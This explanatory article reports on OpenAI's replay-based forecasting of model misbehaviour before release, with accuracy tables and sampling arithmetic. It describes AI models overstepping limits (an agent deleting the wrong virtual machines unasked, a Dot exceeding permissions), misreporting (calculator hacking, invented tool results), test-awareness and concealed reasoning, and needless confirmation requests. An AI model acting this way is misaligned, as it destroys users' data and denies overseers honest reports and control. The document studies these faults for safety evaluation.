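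The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. Software removed identifying details. The researchers included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, conversations by OpenAI employees, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about how a model handles an uploaded contract, and they may miss some of the most private requests.

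The classifiers looked for 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. Flattery itself, the fault in the GPT-4o update, was not on the list, so only the search for new faults could have caught a repeat.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with a test OpenAI already used, which consisted of deliberately difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three releases, the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts missed concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts,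 so they could not show a change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, which is little better than chance.

Before a release, nobody knows which rates will change a lot, so a company would want to know how often a prediction of a large change comes true. The paper's detailed results allow a rough check. Based on the rounded figures, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases. The rate moved in the predicted direction in ten of them, but by at least 1.5-fold in only seven.

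For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried simply guessing that every fault would be as common as it was with GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the real count. The simulation scored better than the guess on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. Unsurprisingly, it did best on faults whose rates had changed. It came closer to the real rate than the guess did for eight of the 11 faults that changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the other nine.

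| Fault, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

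The simulation's forecast for tool results was very good, while a forecast of no change would have missed a threefold rise. But the simulation forecast a slight fall in replies that encourage emotional dependence, and these replies became two and a half times as common. Its errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its combined advantage over the no-change forecast on the other 18 faults.

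After GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the results, OpenAI improved the simulation and replaced its original forecasts. The original forecasts had not beaten the simple guess either. Across all the releases, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, which for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would mean forecasting 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times worse.

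### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched the web. A user who believes it did may trust the answer more. The fault first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misaligned behavior OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT traffic over these releases.

When the researchers had GPT-5.1 answer requests from GPT-5's conversations, their software found calculator hacking. The original replies had not contained this fault, so the result is good evidence that old requests can expose a new one. But the researchers knew about calculator hacking before they ran the search, and it was fairly common, so this one success doesn't show how many subtler faults the software would miss.

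Calculator hacking was also the simulation's worst forecast. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have been off by only about threefold.

### Changed requests and an imperfect replay

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real product. To separate these errors, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its own conversations with the same model. The requests and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rate of a fault came from the replay. To isolate the first error, they compared these replayed replies with GPT-5.4's replayed replies to GPT-5.2's users, so that only the conversations differed.

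forecast ÷ real rate = (effect of changed requests) × (effect of imperfect replay)

The two effects can offset each other, for example if one doubles the forecast and the other halves it. With a perfect replay, the largest error for any fault would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, the imperfect replay must therefore account for at least an eightfold error (21 ÷ 2.5).

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product's, and they have since corrected this. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search or a file may return something different by the time of the replay. Calculator hacking depends on how the model uses a tool, so both problems probably affected it more than they affected, say, hateful language.

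Changes in what people request still affect the forecast. The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week with a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the system prompt caused some of this variation, but the researchers think replaying only the most recent conversations would reduce the forecast error.

Tools are an even bigger problem for agents, because OpenAI can't let an unreleased agent repeat old tasks on live systems, where it might delete something. Instead, a second model simulates what each tool would have returned. To make the results realistic, OpenAI gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some online services. A judge then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when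 the simulating model had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

Later releases provide a little more evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, treats the simulation mainly as a check for large increases in misbehavior. A month and a half later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still called the method "experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. After release, OpenAI could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts for ChatGPT because it had since changed the simulation too much. But when it replayed employees' coding tasks, the results suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would severely overreach more often, such as by deleting data without approval. Monitoring of employees' real use then showed an increase of similar size.

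### Whether models recognize the replay as a test

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real or a test. It labeled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conversations from conventional tests, which often contained obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests seem to have come mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Removing every conversation that resembles a test would therefore leave out some ordinary use.

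The match was worse for a later coding agent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. In 9.6% of the replays, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. Part of the difference may be due to Astra itself, because several models produced the original sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed such signs in 2.8% of the same replayed tasks.

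Astra's replies received 34 flags for severe misbehavior and Sol's received 73. The gap remained when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had shown any suspicion of being tested. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the same report found that Astra was better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning reveals.

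### New products have no conversations to replay

Changes in people's requests caused fairly small forecast errors across four versions of one product, all released within about seven months. Williams and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show what would happen if a model's abilities changed suddenly. If Microsoft had tested Bing Chat before launch by replaying old Bing searches, the test would not have included a two-hour conversation about feelings, because the old Bing could not hold one.

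An existing product's logs can also lack requests that users have learned not to make, as many Siri users had. A company could partly correct for this by estimating how common such requests will become with the new model and giving more weight to the conversations that contain them. But this works only for requests that somebody has already made and that the company expects to become more common.

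The Astra report includes no deployment simulation for Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. OpenAI relied on purpose-written tests, people trying to attack the agents, and its employees' use of them. In one test, a Dot worked through a chain of tasks while its permissions changed, often without anyone telling it. It moderately exceeded its permissions, for example by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of chains with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of chains with ten. OpenAI learned before launch that longer chains are riskier, but because it made up the tasks, the result can't show how often real users will create such chains.

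### How rare a fault a replay can find

Even for an established product, a replay can miss faults that are too rare to appear in the sample. If a fault occurs at rate r and the company replays n conversations, then:

chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − r)^n

For a 95% chance, r has to be about 3 divided by n, which is 0.003% with 100,000 conversations. The last column below uses ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, about 2.6 billion messages a day, and assumes one reply to each.

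| How often the fault occurs | Expected in 100,000 replays | Chance of seeing it at least once | Occurrences per day in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% of replies | 3 | 95% | 78,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 13,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 10% | 2,600 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% | 260 |

A replay of this size would probably miss a one-in-a-million fault that would occur thousands of times a day after the model's release. That would hardly matter if the fault were a clumsy phrase, but the model might instead encourage someone who is planning suicide. OpenAI says its own experiments can't be expected to measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

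A larger sample would help, but it would take about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million fault. The software also has to recognize the fault, which is hard if it appears only once. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misalignment, assuming their software would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. The search found none. If the assumption is right, any new kind probably occurred in fewer than about 0.003% of replies, but they have little evidence about how sensitive the search is.

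Another approach is to replay more of the conversations where failures are likely, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of conversations are about self-harm, and a failure with an overall rate of one in a million occurs only in those. It then occurs in one of every 10,000 self-harm conversations, so replaying 100,000 of them would produce it about ten times. Multiplying the measured rate by 1% gives the overall rate of one in a million.

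This makes the same amount of computing go 100 times further, but the company has to know which conversations the faults occur in. If half of the faults occurred in conversations about something else, the estimate would be half the true rate, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error. Williams and colleagues suggest the approach for future versions and cite four earlier papers on estimating rare failures, but did not test it. They also point out that it would not help with a danger that comes from a new ability if old conversations don't bring it out.

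### Replaying WildChat

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether they could use WildChat instead. It replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each model and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent conversations. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replay correctly predicted which would commit a given fault less often.

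This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old and came from an unusual group of users. Many requests that lead to harmful or dishonest replies have probably changed little since 2023.

The forecasts were much less accurate for faults connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report errors about 37 times as large for six such faults as for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's average error of only 3.6-fold across all eight kinds of misaligned behavior it tracked, including these six. The two figures can't both be simple averages of the same errors, and a few extreme misses may explain the larger one. Replaying WildChat conversations did reproduce one of the six, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at close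 to its real rate.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which helps a classifier tell a lie from a mistake. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold without that reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance. A bigger obstacle is that outsiders have no real rates to compare their forecasts with. They know how accurate the WildChat method is for OpenAI's models only because OpenAI checked it, and nobody seems to have checked it for other companies' models.

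Sheahan and Carroll compared models from four companies by giving 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models and having GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that were also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations to provoke serious misbehavior, the two rankings matched almost exactly. Both tests may be measuring general quality more than any specific danger. GPT-5.4 may also favor other OpenAI models. Using an older OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the ranking, but the two judges could share the same bias.

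### Pilots and staged release

A company has to let some people use a new model to see requests that nobody has made before. It can limit the harm by starting with a few users and adding more as it learns.

Employees are usually the first people to use a new model. OpenAI restricted Astra's use inside the company before allowing more of its staff to use it as a coding agent, and it says this experience shaped the monitoring it put in place for customers. Monitoring of employees' sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol had already found alarming behavior. In one session, an employee authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. OpenAI's employees could recognize the damage and object, but their technical knowledge also makes them a poor guide to what an accountant or a parent would ask an agent to do.

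Outside testers bring a wider range of requests. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, but it doesn't report what they found. The formula for rare faults also applies to rare uses. If each partner were one randomly chosen user, 200 partners would have a 95% chance of revealing a use shared by 1.5% of people, but only an 18% chance for one shared by 0.1%. GOV.UK Chat's pilots, with more than 10,000 people, could be expected to reveal uses shared by only 0.03%. The chatbot's answers also became more accurate over those pilots. This is some of the better evidence that a pilot can improve a product, although the team would probably have made some of the improvements anyway.

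A pilot helps only if someone acts on the results. Microsoft seems not to have acted on the early complaint about its chatbot in India.

A company can also loosen a model's restrictions in stages, instead of expanding access in stages. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with strict safeguards against hacking. It acknowledged that they would interfere with some harmless requests and said it would reduce this interference as it learned from real use. In the meantime, it let people whose requests were blocked retry with a less capable model.

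Once a new product has its first users, the company can replay their conversations to test the next version. But the first users may differ greatly from later ones, as Claude Code's programmers differed from the office workers who took up Cowork. The company would therefore need to keep replacing old conversations with new ones as its audience grows.
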